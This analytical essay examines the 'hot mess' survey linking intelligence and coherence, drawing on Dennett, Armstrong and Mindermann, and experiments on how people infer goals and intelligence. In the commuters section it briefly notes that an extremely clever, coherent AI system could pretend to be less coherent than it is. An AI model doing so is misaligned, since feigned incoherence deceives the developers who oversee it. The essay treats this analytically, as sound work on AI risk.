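The intelligence question is shorter and asks how intelligent the entity is. Raters are told to judge capability, explicitly leave out competence, and ignore as far as possible how effectively the entity uses its intelligence. This helps keep the two questions separate. If raters gave credit for effectiveness, an entity that wasted half its effort on conflicting aims would rank lower on both intelligence and coherence.

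The instruction is hard to follow because people learn what an entity can do mostly from what it does. A rater can sometimes judge capability from an entity's best moments. For example, a chess player who has beaten grandmasters but usually loses by forgetting the clock is plainly capable but not very competent. It is much harder to separate the US Congress's intelligence from how Congress uses it. A rater could add up its members' abilities and place it near the top, or go by the laws it passes and place it lower.

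The rater who put every organization above every human took something like the first approach. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that groups are always smarter than their members, and quotes Terry Pratchett's joke that a mob's IQ is the IQ of its dumbest member divided by the number of people in it.

Leaving out competence may even push the two rankings in opposite directions. If effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the fraction of it that an entity applies coherently, then

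coherent fraction = effectiveness / capability.

Suppose everyone can see that a government achieves 20 on some scale. Someone who puts its capability at 40 will conclude that it uses half that capability coherently, while someone who puts it at 100 will conclude that it uses a fifth. Even though the intelligence and coherence raters are separate groups, scientists in both may overestimate the government's capability, in which case the first group will rate its intelligence too high and the second will rate its coherence too low. How much this affected the survey depends on how many coherence raters thought in terms of wasted ability, which nobody recorded.

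### A single scale for oaks, companies and image classifiers

Even a rater who could separate capability from competence would have to rank very different capabilities against each other. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that nobody can do this without arbitrary choices. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An entity can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others. To combine these results into one number, someone has to divide the goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts, and there is no uniquely correct way to do either.

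A small invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose an oak scores 0 out of 10 for labeling photographs, 9 for getting through a drought and 0 for negotiating a lease. An image classifier scores 9, 0 and 0 on the same tasks, and a company scores 6, 4 and 9. Their overall intelligence depends on how much each task counts:

| | Equal weights | Photographs count for 80 percent | Drought counts for 80 percent |
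|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 3.0 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Image classifier | 3.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Company | 6.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 |

In the last two columns, the remaining tasks count for 10 percent each. Any of the three entities can come first, depending on the weights. A rater who says that getting through a drought takes no intelligence is in effect giving that task a weight of zero. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people tend to favor the tasks and surroundings that suit humans, and compare this to a dolphin faulting us for our poor skills in its environment.

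Mistakes are also a poor guide to an entity's place on the scale. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Many critics have concluded that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They also cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people cannot see. A rater who knew only about the errors might rank a classifier low for both intelligence and coherence, although the consistent response behind the errors would count in favor of its coherence.

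The raters agreed fairly closely about intelligence, but this does not answer the argument, because they may have given different abilities similar weights. The argument has less force for some comparisons. A language model that does better than an earlier version at almost every task will rank higher under almost any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale discards a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. They find weak correlations across animal species, so the problem affects comparisons among living creatures as well as comparisons between creatures and companies. The list also included different kinds of machine learning models, such as a Go program and systems that process images.

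The hot mess hypothesis has the same difficulty as the survey, because it is about what happens as agents become "more intelligent". If different weights rank the same agents differently, the hypothesis could hold for one ranking and fail for another.

### Do vague questions suit a vague argument?

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that "intelligent" and "coherent" have no accepted, measurable definitions and that people interpret them in very different ways. He considers this fine in a sense, because the argument for catastrophe from misaligned AI "relies on the same fuzzy concepts". If people argue in ordinary language that smarter machines will be more coherent, he thinks it is reasonable to measure how people apply those words to things that already exist.

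This works well against someone who never says what coherence means. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would make the same complaint about many forecasts of superintelligence, which also assume a single scale that runs from simple programs past humans. But people can use the word "coherence" for different concepts. People who argue about superintelligence are asking whether a system will steer the world toward particular outcomes. A rater who puts an oak near the top because it is easy to describe is answering a different question. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that his raters may have understood "coherence" differently from the people who argue about AI risk.

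His reply also gives little support to his own conclusion, because if these concepts are too vague to support an argument that AI will be catastrophic, they are also too vague to support advising people to worry less about it.

In a 2026 reply to RobertM about the follow-up paper, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that he prefers simple definitions that researchers can put into practice. RobertM had claimed that a rock would count as extremely coherent by the paper's measure. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the rock's coherence is undefined until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare what the rock does with the ideal result. The 2023 prompt specified neither for any of the 60 entities.

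## Could an entity look incoherent only because observers cannot model it?

An entity can look incoherent only because observers don't understand it, and Sohl-Dickstein raised this as a possible problem with his own result. He wrote that a well-motivated action looks incoherent to people who don't understand it, and that people have a harder time working out the objectives and plans of a smarter entity. For example, crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but look less coherent because people understand fewer of their actions.

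A sea anemone stings whatever brushes its tentacles and pulls them in when disturbed. A crow's behavior can be harder to interpret. Suppose a crow buries a nut, digs it up a minute later and buries it somewhere else. It seems indecisive unless the observer notices a second crow watching from a fence and realizes that the first is protecting its food.

Readers of the survey proposed similar explanations. One argued that intelligent agents are often general, and that a general agent's behavior is hard to predict from its goals because it has so many ways to pursue them. A thermostat has one way to warm a room. A person who feels cold might shut a window, put on a sweater, make tea or call the landlord. The person may well be more goal-directed than the thermostat, which only reacts, but seems less coherent to someone trying to predict their next action. The reader thought this mattered most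 for comparisons between very different agents, such as two species or two AI models, and was less sure that it applied to comparisons between people or between organizations. Langosco made the related point that simple behavior is easier to describe as maximizing something.

Another reader suggested that smarter things may look incoherent because they operate in more kinds of places. People judge a thing's coherence by what it does where they expect to find it. Something that turns up in more kinds of places will do more kinds of things, and people may mistake that variety for incoherence. Gwern replied that simple things live in just as many places. Amoebas live wherever humans do, and at the bottom of ponds too. Ants have spread over most of the planet, while sloths live in only a few kinds of habitat. ResNet-18 is small and fast, so it probably runs on more kinds of devices than CLIP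 does. Gwern thought that smarter things differ in how varied their behavior is. Complexity takes resources, and humans can sustain it because it gives them power over their surroundings.

The proposal was about where observers expect to find ants, whereas Gwern's point, though correct, is about where ants live. A rater may picture ants only on a kitchen floor. Gwern also mentions that some ant colonies hold bloodless "tournaments", after which the losers let themselves be killed or enslaved. A rater who has never heard of this has a poor model of ants, but no failed prediction that would lead them to rate ants as less coherent. Being hard to model lowers an entity's rating only if the rater notices the difficulty, and people probably notice it more often with crows, companies and politicians than with ants.

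### Three commuters

Consistent behavior can look like noise. For example, three people drive to work every morning and can take either a bridge or a tunnel. Nora likes the view from the bridge and always takes it. Omar wants a short trip, so he checks a traffic app and takes whichever route is clear. Each route is clear on half the mornings, in no regular order. Priya also wants a short trip, but she tosses a coin to choose.

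Two observers stand at the fork and try to predict each driver's choice. One of them can see the traffic app and the other cannot. In the long run, they are right this often:

| | Observer without the app | Observer with the app |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 100% | 100% |
| Omar | 50% | 100% |
| Priya | 50% | 50% |

The observer without the app could watch for another thousand mornings and still not tell Omar from Priya. Omar's choices follow the traffic, which this observer cannot see, so they look like coin tosses. The observer would call Nora coherent and the other two erratic, although Omar pursues his goal as consistently as Nora does.

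Predictions of Omar improve in proportion to how often the observer sees the app. An observer who sees it on 60 percent of mornings and guesses on the rest predicts Omar correctly 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 percent of the time, but still predicts Priya correctly only 50 percent of the time.

The example also weakens one of Sohl-Dickstein's reassurances, that an incoherent AI would be visibly incoherent at every stage of its development. Developers who saw erratic behavior could be looking at a system like Priya, or at one like Omar whose cues they had not found. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that an extremely clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent.

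### When the trend reverses

The commuters make it possible to say more exactly what the confound does to a rating. Let the observer's shortfall be the accuracy of a fully informed observer minus the accuracy of the actual one. For the observer without the app, the shortfall is 0 for Nora, 0.5 for Omar and 0 for Priya. It can take the place of modeling difficulty in the rough formula for a rating:

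coherence rating = *a* × goal-consistency − *b* × shortfall + noise.

The weight *b* is how much the rater blames the entity for the rater's own failed predictions. Suppose Nora and Omar have a goal-consistency of 1, since they always take the route that serves their goal, and Priya has 0.5, since she does so half the time. Suppose also that *a* is 1 and there is no noise. If *b* is 1, the ratings are 1 for Nora, 0.5 for Omar and 0.5 for Priya, which match how often the rater's predictions came true. If *b* is 0.4, because the rater suspects that Omar knows something the rater doesn't, Omar gets 0.8. If *b* is 0, the ratings equal goal-consistency.

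To see what this does across many entities, write *C* for the coherence rating, *G* for goal-consistency, *D* for the shortfall and *I* for the intelligence rating. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so if the noise is again unrelated to intelligence,

cov(*C*, *I*) = *a* cov(*G*, *I*) − *b* cov(*D*, *I*).

If goal-consistency is flat, meaning that it neither rises nor falls with intelligence, the first term is zero. The covariance is then negative whenever smarter entities are harder to model and raters hold this against them at all. If goal-consistency rises with intelligence, the covariance is still negative as long as

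*b* cov(*D*, *I*) > *a* cov(*G*, *I*).

Here are four invented entities whose goal-consistency rises with intelligence, with *a* set to 1:

| Intelligence rating | Goal-consistency | Shortfall | Coherence rating if *b* = 1 | Coherence rating if *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

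With each step in intelligence, goal-consistency rises by 0.05 and the shortfall by 0.15. The coherence rating therefore changes by 0.05 − 0.15*b*, which is negative when *b* is more than one third. If a survey only ranked these entities, the rank correlation between intelligence and coherence would be −1 if *b* were 1, and +1 if *b* were 0.2. The only difference between the two cases is how much the raters allow for their own ignorance, which nobody has measured for the people in the 2023 survey.

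### Why failed predictions are ambiguous

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described the kind of reasoning that the survey asked for. He considered someone playing against a chess computer so complex that even its designers cannot predict its moves from its program. The player's best hope is to assume that the computer wants to win, work out its most rational move given what it knows, and expect that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his account, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer tries to predict it.

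A prediction of this kind can fail because the computer plays badly, because the player has misjudged the computer's goals or information, because several moves are equally good, or because the player is worse at chess than the computer. Only the first is a flaw in the computer's play, but in every case the player sees only an unexpected move. An observer less intelligent than the entity will fail more often for lack of skill, so more intelligent entities should tend to be harder to model.

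Dennett also noticed a habit that would make *b* smaller. When people behave unexpectedly, we first suppose that they did not hear, do not speak English or want something else, before we conclude that they are irrational. If the raters did the same for everything on the list, they would have blamed few of their own failed predictions on the entities. But looking for such explanations takes time, and the raters had 60 entities to sort, so they may not have done it.

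Twenty years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked when a pattern is really there. He printed grids of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternated with ten white ones, forming bars, and then added random errors. You could send someone such a grid by listing the color of every dot, but if there are few errors, it takes less information to send the rule and a list of exceptions. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He noted that the bars are obvious to the eye, but people would struggle to find any order in the same data if it came as a string of coded digits.

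Omar's choices fit this account well. Recording 900 of his mornings without mentioning the traffic means listing all 900 choices, but an observer who already has the traffic records can just write that he took the clear route each time. Priya's choices need a full list even with the traffic records. Omar's choices follow a real pattern, but whether an observer can find it depends on what else the observer knows.

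Knowledge has this effect even when everyone sees the same thing. Dennett cites the finding that expert chess players can recall a position from a real game almost perfectly after a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed randomly. Novices find both boards equally hard to recall. The raters' training might make some of them experts on the models, but it would leave them close to novices on how a charity or a government works.

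Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found a pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is more complicated but fails only about 5 percent of the time. Jones is unimpressed, because his rule is easy to apply and he can place more bets, and both men make money. A rater with 60 entities to sort has good reason to use a simple rule, as Jones does, and will count as noise some behavior that a more patient observer could explain.

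Dennett's account also raises a problem for the equation, which assumes that every entity has a true level of goal-consistency. He argues that two interpretations of the same person could predict equally well over the long run but fail on different occasions, and that there may be no further fact about which failures were lapses by the person and which were errors in the interpretation. In such a case, goal-consistency has no single exact value. But some judgments of coherence can still be better than others. The observer with the traffic app, for example, predicts Omar better than the observer without it and predicts everyone else at least as well.

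### Can full knowledge of behavior settle the matter?

The observer who could not predict Omar lacked information, but more information would not always be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even an observer who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation could not work out what the agent wants from its behavior alone.

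They split the explanation of an agent's behavior into a reward function *R*, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the agent's policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because one possible planner always produces π, whatever the reward function is.

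Ben enrolls in an evening course every January and drops it every February. He may want to learn Italian but plan badly, because he forgets each winter how tired he will be. Or he may only want the pleasure of a fresh start, which he gets every year. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so an observer can't tell from it whether Ben is inconsistent or very good at getting what he wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot identify an agent's goals by choosing the explanation with the shortest description, because some of the shortest explanations are absurd. One uses a utility function that rewards the agent for whatever it does, which makes any agent perfectly rational. In another, the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy. In a third, the agent wants the exact opposite of what it does and always chooses the worst available action. An observer looking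 for the simplest explanation could therefore conclude that the same entity is perfectly consistent, has no goals, or always works against its own goals. Even a sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which both the goals and the planning are reversed.

The argument about simplicity is less secure than the one-line proof. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for a "reasonable" language, which the authors define only up to a constant. They conjecture that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones, and give qualitative reasons for thinking so.

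People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, or beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People cannot get these assumptions from observation alone, and the assumptions are not the same for everyone. The paper cites a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

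These assumptions work best for other humans. Most people would guess that Ben wanted to learn Italian, because they know what it is like to give up on a course. Nobody knows what it is like to be a charity or an image classifier, so raters have to guess its goals before they can judge how consistently it pursues them. This would help explain why the raters agreed about intelligence and disagreed about coherence, though they may also have simply read the question differently. Raters who choose different goals for the same entity add noise, but their assumptions would produce the trend only if most of them chose goals that made the smarter entities look less coherent.

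### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

So far, the observers have tried to predict an entity's actions. An observer who cannot do that may still be able to predict the result of those actions, which is a serious objection to the confound.

An observer who cannot predict an entity's actions can sometimes still predict the outcome. In chess, Dennett estimates that reasoning from a player's goals usually rules out only ninety percent of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three, and an observer who picks one of them at random will often be wrong. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so he would predict the same move for either of them in the same position, but he is confident that Kasparov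 will win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict a single turn, but he knows where the car will end up. He can know this only if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

*Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong article, uses a thought experiment to distinguish unpredictable intelligent play from random play. An observer assigns a probability to each move that the chess computer Deep Blue might make. An imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. If the observer gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance, RandomBlue plays each of them 5 percent of the time. The observer has the same expectations about each move of the two programs but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move is probably better than anything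 the observer had found if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

Omar and Priya differ in the same way. Suppose the clear route takes 20 minutes and the jammed one 40. Omar's trip always takes 20 minutes, while Priya's takes 30 on average and varies from day to day. An observer at the office door who knows only that both want a short trip can tell them apart within a couple of weeks, without knowing about the app.

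An observer who judges by results should see coherence in a smarter entity even if its actions are baffling. Difficulty in modeling smarter entities could explain the survey's trend only if the raters judged them by their actions or did not recognize what they were trying to achieve.

An entity may still look coherent to observers who don't recognize its exact goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical case in which people find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell from how efficiently it moves energy that someone designed it for a purpose, even without knowing the purpose. Similarly, a rater who has no idea what a company is planning can see that it hires people, raises money and opens offices. Raters would mistake a coherent entity for an incoherent one only if they also missed these signs of purpose or didn't count them as coherence.

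The survey's prompt emphasizes actions. It asked how well an entity's "behavior" fits a utility function or a set of goals and did not mention results. But a set of goals is mostly a set of results that the entity wants, so some raters may have considered results while others considered only actions.

### Oaks, Congress and machines that classify images

The confound is more plausible for some entities on the list than for others. An oak rarely surprises raters. They know that it grows, drops its leaves and makes acorns, and they can judge its success by looking at it. They do not know much of what happens inside a tree, but they would not notice that they don't. So the confound does not affect the oak's rating, but it lowers the ratings of entities that surprise people more.

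An informed rater could understand the US Congress very well and rank it low on coherence because of that understanding. Raters cannot see most of the private bargaining behind a law, and an expert could explain many votes that puzzle outsiders. But the explanation would usually be that a member wanted to be reelected or that a party wanted to block its rival, which makes the members easier to understand without giving Congress as a whole a consistent goal. Its parties openly want opposite things, and one majority may repeal what the last one passed. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that some raters were asking whether an entity has distinct subpersonalities, which would also put Congress near the bottom, even if raters could model it easily.

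The raters had an advantage with image classifiers, because machine learning researchers know how these systems work and what people use them for. A classifier that always labels images correctly does what its users want, so raters who judged by results would tend to rank better classifiers higher for coherence. The survey found the opposite trend among machine learning models. One explanation is that the more capable models on the list do more kinds of work, so it is harder to say what result they should achieve. For example, CLIP, which relates images to text, has many more uses than a program that sorts pictures into fixed categories.

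AlphaGo is the clearest example because its goal of winning at Go is well known, and it wins with moves that few people can predict. One reader objected to a measure of coherence that ranks an ant above AlphaGo. Raters would be unlikely to produce that ranking if they judged by results, but they might if they judged by how easy the actions are to follow, or if they put all the machines at the bottom for some unrelated reason.

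A language model can be incoherent even if an observer could predict its behavior. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that models' odd behavior changes with the random seed, a number that determines the chance choices a model makes as it writes. An observer who knew the seed could in principle predict the output exactly, but that would not make the model more consistent. In the same way, a camera on Priya's coin would make her perfectly predictable but no more consistent, because the coin has nothing to do with the traffic. Responding to a hidden cue is coherent only if it serves the entity's goal. If a model gives a right answer with one seed and a wrong one with another, the variation is a real failure to pursue the goal of answering correctly.

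People's knowledge of themselves also limits this explanation. Someone who quits a course each February knows more about their own goals than any observer does, and may still call it self-sabotage. One participant in the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* reports leaving far more value unused as an adult than as an infant. This is some evidence that human inconsistency is more than an appearance. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because the participant has direct knowledge of being an adult but can judge infancy only from the outside, and sea anemones cannot give comparable reports.

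### What would count against the confound

Anyone can explain away an entity's apparent incoherence by supposing that it has a plan nobody has discovered. If that supposition were enough, no rating could be evidence of incoherence, and the modeling explanation would fit any behavior, like a utility function that rewards an agent for whatever it does.

The explanation is testable. If an entity really is consistent, people who know it well should rank it higher for coherence than outsiders do. If researchers who spend years with crows ranked them no higher than other people did, it would be hard to argue that crows only look incoherent. If employees generally ranked their own companies lower than outsiders did, outsiders would be missing incoherence because they know the companies less well.

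If entities look incoherent because observers cannot predict them, simple but unpredictable creatures should also get low coherence ratings. A housefly is not very intelligent, but its path around a room is hard to predict. If raters judge it about as coherent as the oak anyway, unpredictability affects their ratings less than this explanation requires. The trend of lower coherence with higher intelligence should also shrink or disappear within any group whose members raters can model about equally well. The people on the list come closest to such a group, and the trend among them seems weak, although the list's narrow range of human intelligence could have the same effect.

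Jones and Brown's bets offer a fair rule for judging a single entity. Brown could justifiably call Jones's noise a pattern after predicting items that Jones could not. Dennett notes that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, and that its defenders may then have to add ever stranger claims to save it, such as that a woman thought the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil. Someone who says that the crow moved its nut because another crow was watching can bet that the first crow will leave its next nut alone when no other crow is around.

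## What do experiments show about how people judge goals, minds and intelligence?

The difficulty of modeling an entity can distort its coherence rating only if people treat their own failed predictions as evidence that the entity is incoherent. Psychologists do not seem to have tested this by comparing coherence ratings with a known level of goal-consistency. Their experiments on closely related judgments do not all support the same explanation of the survey.

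### Detours in a maze

A woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, but she may also have changed her mind or finished an errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people choose among such explanations by assuming that others act efficiently. An observer considers what someone with each possible goal would do, and favors the goals that make the observed actions likely:

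P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The first factor on the right comes from the observer's assumption that the agent usually takes the most efficient route but sometimes takes a worse one. A number β sets how often this happens. When β is high, the agent almost always takes the most efficient route, and when β is 0, it moves at random.

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of this model, which differ in the goals that the observer considers. In the simplest version, the agent has one fixed goal. In another, the goal can change along the way, and in a third, the agent can make a stop before its final goal. The researchers then showed people a dot moving through a maze, described it as an intelligent alien, and asked which of three marked goals it was heading for. Sixteen people did this while the dot was still on its way. Sixteen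 others saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The predictions of each version had these correlations with people's judgments:

| | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Goal with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging along the way | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Judging afterward | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

In a third experiment, 23 people saw up to four paths taken by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. If it had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through one spot, they expected it to do so again. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the version with stops and −0.03 with those of the version with a fixed goal.

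Participants looked for a purpose behind the aliens' detours and usually found one, rather than treating every detour as a mistake in pursuing a single fixed goal. This is evidence against the idea that people readily blame an agent for behavior they did not expect. But the mazes made purposes easy to find. The goals were labeled, the whole path stayed on the screen, and the researchers had said that the aliens were intelligent. Someone who ranks a charity for coherence has to recall both its goals and what it has done.

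### When the observer considers too few goals

The same model predicts what happens when an observer has too simple an idea of what an agent wants. Suppose a man can drive home from work directly or by a detour that costs 2 units more. He takes the detour every Friday, which is one working day in five. An observer who thinks he only wants to get home has to find a β that makes him take the direct road 80 percent of the time:

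1 / (1 + e^(−2β)) = 0.8

This gives a β of about 0.69 for the first observer, who sees the man make a mistake every week. A second observer knows that he buys fish on Fridays, and so sees him take the best route every day. For this observer, no β is too high to fit his behavior.

Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted their models to the first experiment. The model with a fixed goal matched people's judgments best with a β of 0.5, and the model with changing goals matched them best with a β of 2.0. Because the fixed-goal model allowed fewer goals, fitting the same aliens' behavior required a lower β, which means noisier actions. The researchers never asked participants how erratic the aliens were, so these values describe only the models.

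In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go. The best β for the version with changing goals fell from 2.0 to 0.5, although the paths came from the same set. Baker and colleagues suggest that the new instruction may have led people to assume noisier aliens, but also that judging an earlier moment may be harder. If the instruction was responsible, people expect less consistency from an agent when they hear that nobody understands it well. Raters who realize they know little about a company might make the same assumption.

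### Clever mice and lucky mice

In some experiments on how people judge intelligence, the researchers knew exactly how each agent planned. In *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues showed people films of a computer-generated mouse looking for a treat in a maze. Some mice searched as efficiently as possible. Others made occasional random moves, forgot where they had already looked, or started with correct information about where the treat was. In the story the mouse did not know where to look, so the researchers used this last kind to imitate luck.

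Twelve people rated 30 films in the first experiment, and 30 people rated 40 films in the second. The scale ran from 1 to 5, and the average ratings included these:

| Mouse | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient and lucky | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Efficient but unlucky | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Occasional random moves | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Knew where the treat was | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Very forgetful and inefficient | 1.6 | 1.2 |

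Like Omar, the commuter with the traffic app, the mouse that knew the treat's location got what it wanted by using information that the observer did not know about. In the first experiment, people rated it about 0.8 points below the efficient and lucky mouse. Some of its moves looked poor because people compared them with those of a sensible mouse that did not know where the treat was. So an observer's mistake about what an agent knows can lower the agent's rating, at least for intelligence.

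In the second experiment, this penalty largely disappeared. Kryven and colleagues found that 19 of the 30 participants judged the mouse's strategy, while the other 11 mostly judged the outcome. People who judge by outcome don't mind if an agent's moves make no sense to them. Those 11 participants rated an efficient mouse 1.54 points higher when it was lucky than when it was not.

Kryven, Ullman and colleagues followed this up with three more experiments in *Plans or Outcomes* (2021). They found that people used both plans and results to judge intelligence, and still judged the plan when they could not see the result. The weight a person gave to each correlated with how well they did at cognitive reflection, which roughly means thinking past the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers conclude that people rely on results when they have little context or little mental capacity to spare.

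The hot mess survey gave its raters little of either, so they may have relied on results. If so, a clever entity would not get a low rating just because its methods were baffling. But everyone knew that success in the maze meant finding the treat, whereas a rater has to decide what Congress or a language model should achieve before judging it by its results.

The very forgetful and inefficient mouse got the lowest intelligence rating in both experiments, so behavior that looked erratic also looked stupid. If people had also rated the mice for coherence, the two ratings would probably have risen together. In the survey, however, coherence ratings fell as intelligence ratings rose. One reason could be that the survey's intelligence raters had instructions to ignore competence, whereas people rating a mouse could see little else. Another could be that the mice all wanted the same thing and could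 only walk. When entities differ in how many kinds of things they can do, raters have more reasons to call one intelligent and another coherent.

### Adaptability and simplicity

Many researchers do think of intelligence as the ability to do new kinds of things. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers which criteria matter for their use of the word. The respondents came from fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience, so they resemble the survey's raters more than the public does. These are some of the results:

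| Criterion | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Generalization (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% |
| Adaptability (coping with new environments or tasks) | 83% |
| Reasoning | 83% |
| Planning | 70% |
| Goal achievement | 55% |

Researchers who chose generalization also tended to choose adaptability. Højer and colleagues found almost no significant differences between fields, occupations or career stages. This fits the close agreement among the hot mess survey's intelligence raters, although people can choose the same criteria and still disagree about whether a particular entity, such as a sloth, meets them. Many respondents dropped out when they reached the questions about intelligence, which suggests that the word is hard to define even for people who volunteer for a survey about it.

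If adaptability counts as intelligence, adaptable behavior can raise an entity's intelligence rating and lower its coherence rating. A limpet clings to a rock and scrapes off algae, while a raccoon opens bins, unties bags and climbs through cat flaps. An intelligence rater will give the raccoon credit for coping with many different tasks. A coherence rater looking for a short utility function will find one more easily for the limpet. The raccoon would rank higher for intelligence and lower for coherence, even if both animals pursued food equally consistently. Højer and colleagues didn't ask anyone about coherence. Their results make this explanation plausible but do not show that the raters reasoned this way.

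*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025) gives more direct evidence that one feature of an agent can affect two judgments differently. Participants learned a simple programming language for steering a robot through mazes, then saw pairs of programs running on the same maze. Some judged which program was better, and others judged which would solve more mazes. The second of the paper's two experiments had 323 participants after exclusions.

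In some pairs, one program was shorter, but both took the same number of steps and could solve about the same share of all mazes. Of the people asked which program was better, 66 percent chose the shorter one. Of those asked which would solve more mazes, only 44 percent did, so most of them thought the longer program was more capable, although it was not. If survey raters treat "coherent" the way these participants treated "better", they will tend to rank more complicated entities higher for intelligence and lower for coherence. However, the effect on judgments of capability was small, and people can think a program is better for many reasons unrelated to coherence.

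The experiment also shows that seeing how an agent works can be little help in judging its ability. In other pairs, one program could solve many more mazes than the other. Participants could read all the code, which was only about eight blocks long, and watch it run. When asked which program would solve more mazes, 63 percent chose correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Most had never programmed, so the survey's raters would probably have done better. But an image classifier has far more parts than one of these programs, and knowing how engineers build and train it may not tell a rater much about what it will do.

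### Unpredictable gadgets

People sometimes respond to unpredictable objects by crediting them with a mind. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, asked 32 people to rate 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Half of the participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. The others read that it would do one or the other, with no way to choose. Each participant rated 15 gadgets with a predictable description and 15 with an unpredictable one. The ratings for mind combined questions about intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were:

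| | Predictable gadgets | Unpredictable gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Efficiency | 4.11 | 3.34 |

So the same change in an object's description raised one rating and lowered another. The survey would show this pattern if people rate intelligence the way they rate mind, and coherence the way they rate efficiency.

The first of these assumptions is doubtful. A person can think a gadget has a will of its own without thinking it clever, and the forgetful, inefficient mice got very low ratings for intelligence. The mice may have done worse because their wandering kept them from the treat, whereas both of Clocky's tricks get its owner out of bed. The drop in efficiency is also not a general result. In another experiment, 55 museum visitors asked a simulated robot ten yes-or-no questions. They gave it higher ratings for mind when it answered yes half the time than when it gave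 the same answer eight times out of ten, but its ratings for efficiency did not differ significantly.

People might also say that a gadget has a mind of its own without meaning it literally. To test this, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people as they rated gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is often active when people think about others' minds. This is some evidence that the participants meant it literally, but the same area is also active during other tasks, such as processing rewards.

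The clearest evidence that a rating can depend on the observer comes from an experiment in which everyone rated the same robot. Sixty-three people watched videos of it doing things like clearing a table, and each video stopped before the end. Some had to predict what the robot would do next and were told they would earn a dollar for each correct answer. They rated the robot an average of 2.20 out of 7 for having a mind, while people who only watched rated it 1.65. Wanting to predict the robot made people see more of a mind in it. Nobody paid the survey's raters to predict anything, but they had surely spent more effort trying to understand some of the entities than others.

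An experiment by Waytz and colleagues complicates the link with modeling difficulty. They asked 42 people to write about a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, describing two as if they were human and two objectively. People felt they understood and could predict the humanized ones better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the survey's raters likewise thought of a crow or a company as a person, they may have found it easier to understand, which would have raised its coherence rating. However, the researchers did not test whether anyone's predictions improved.

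### Persons and groups

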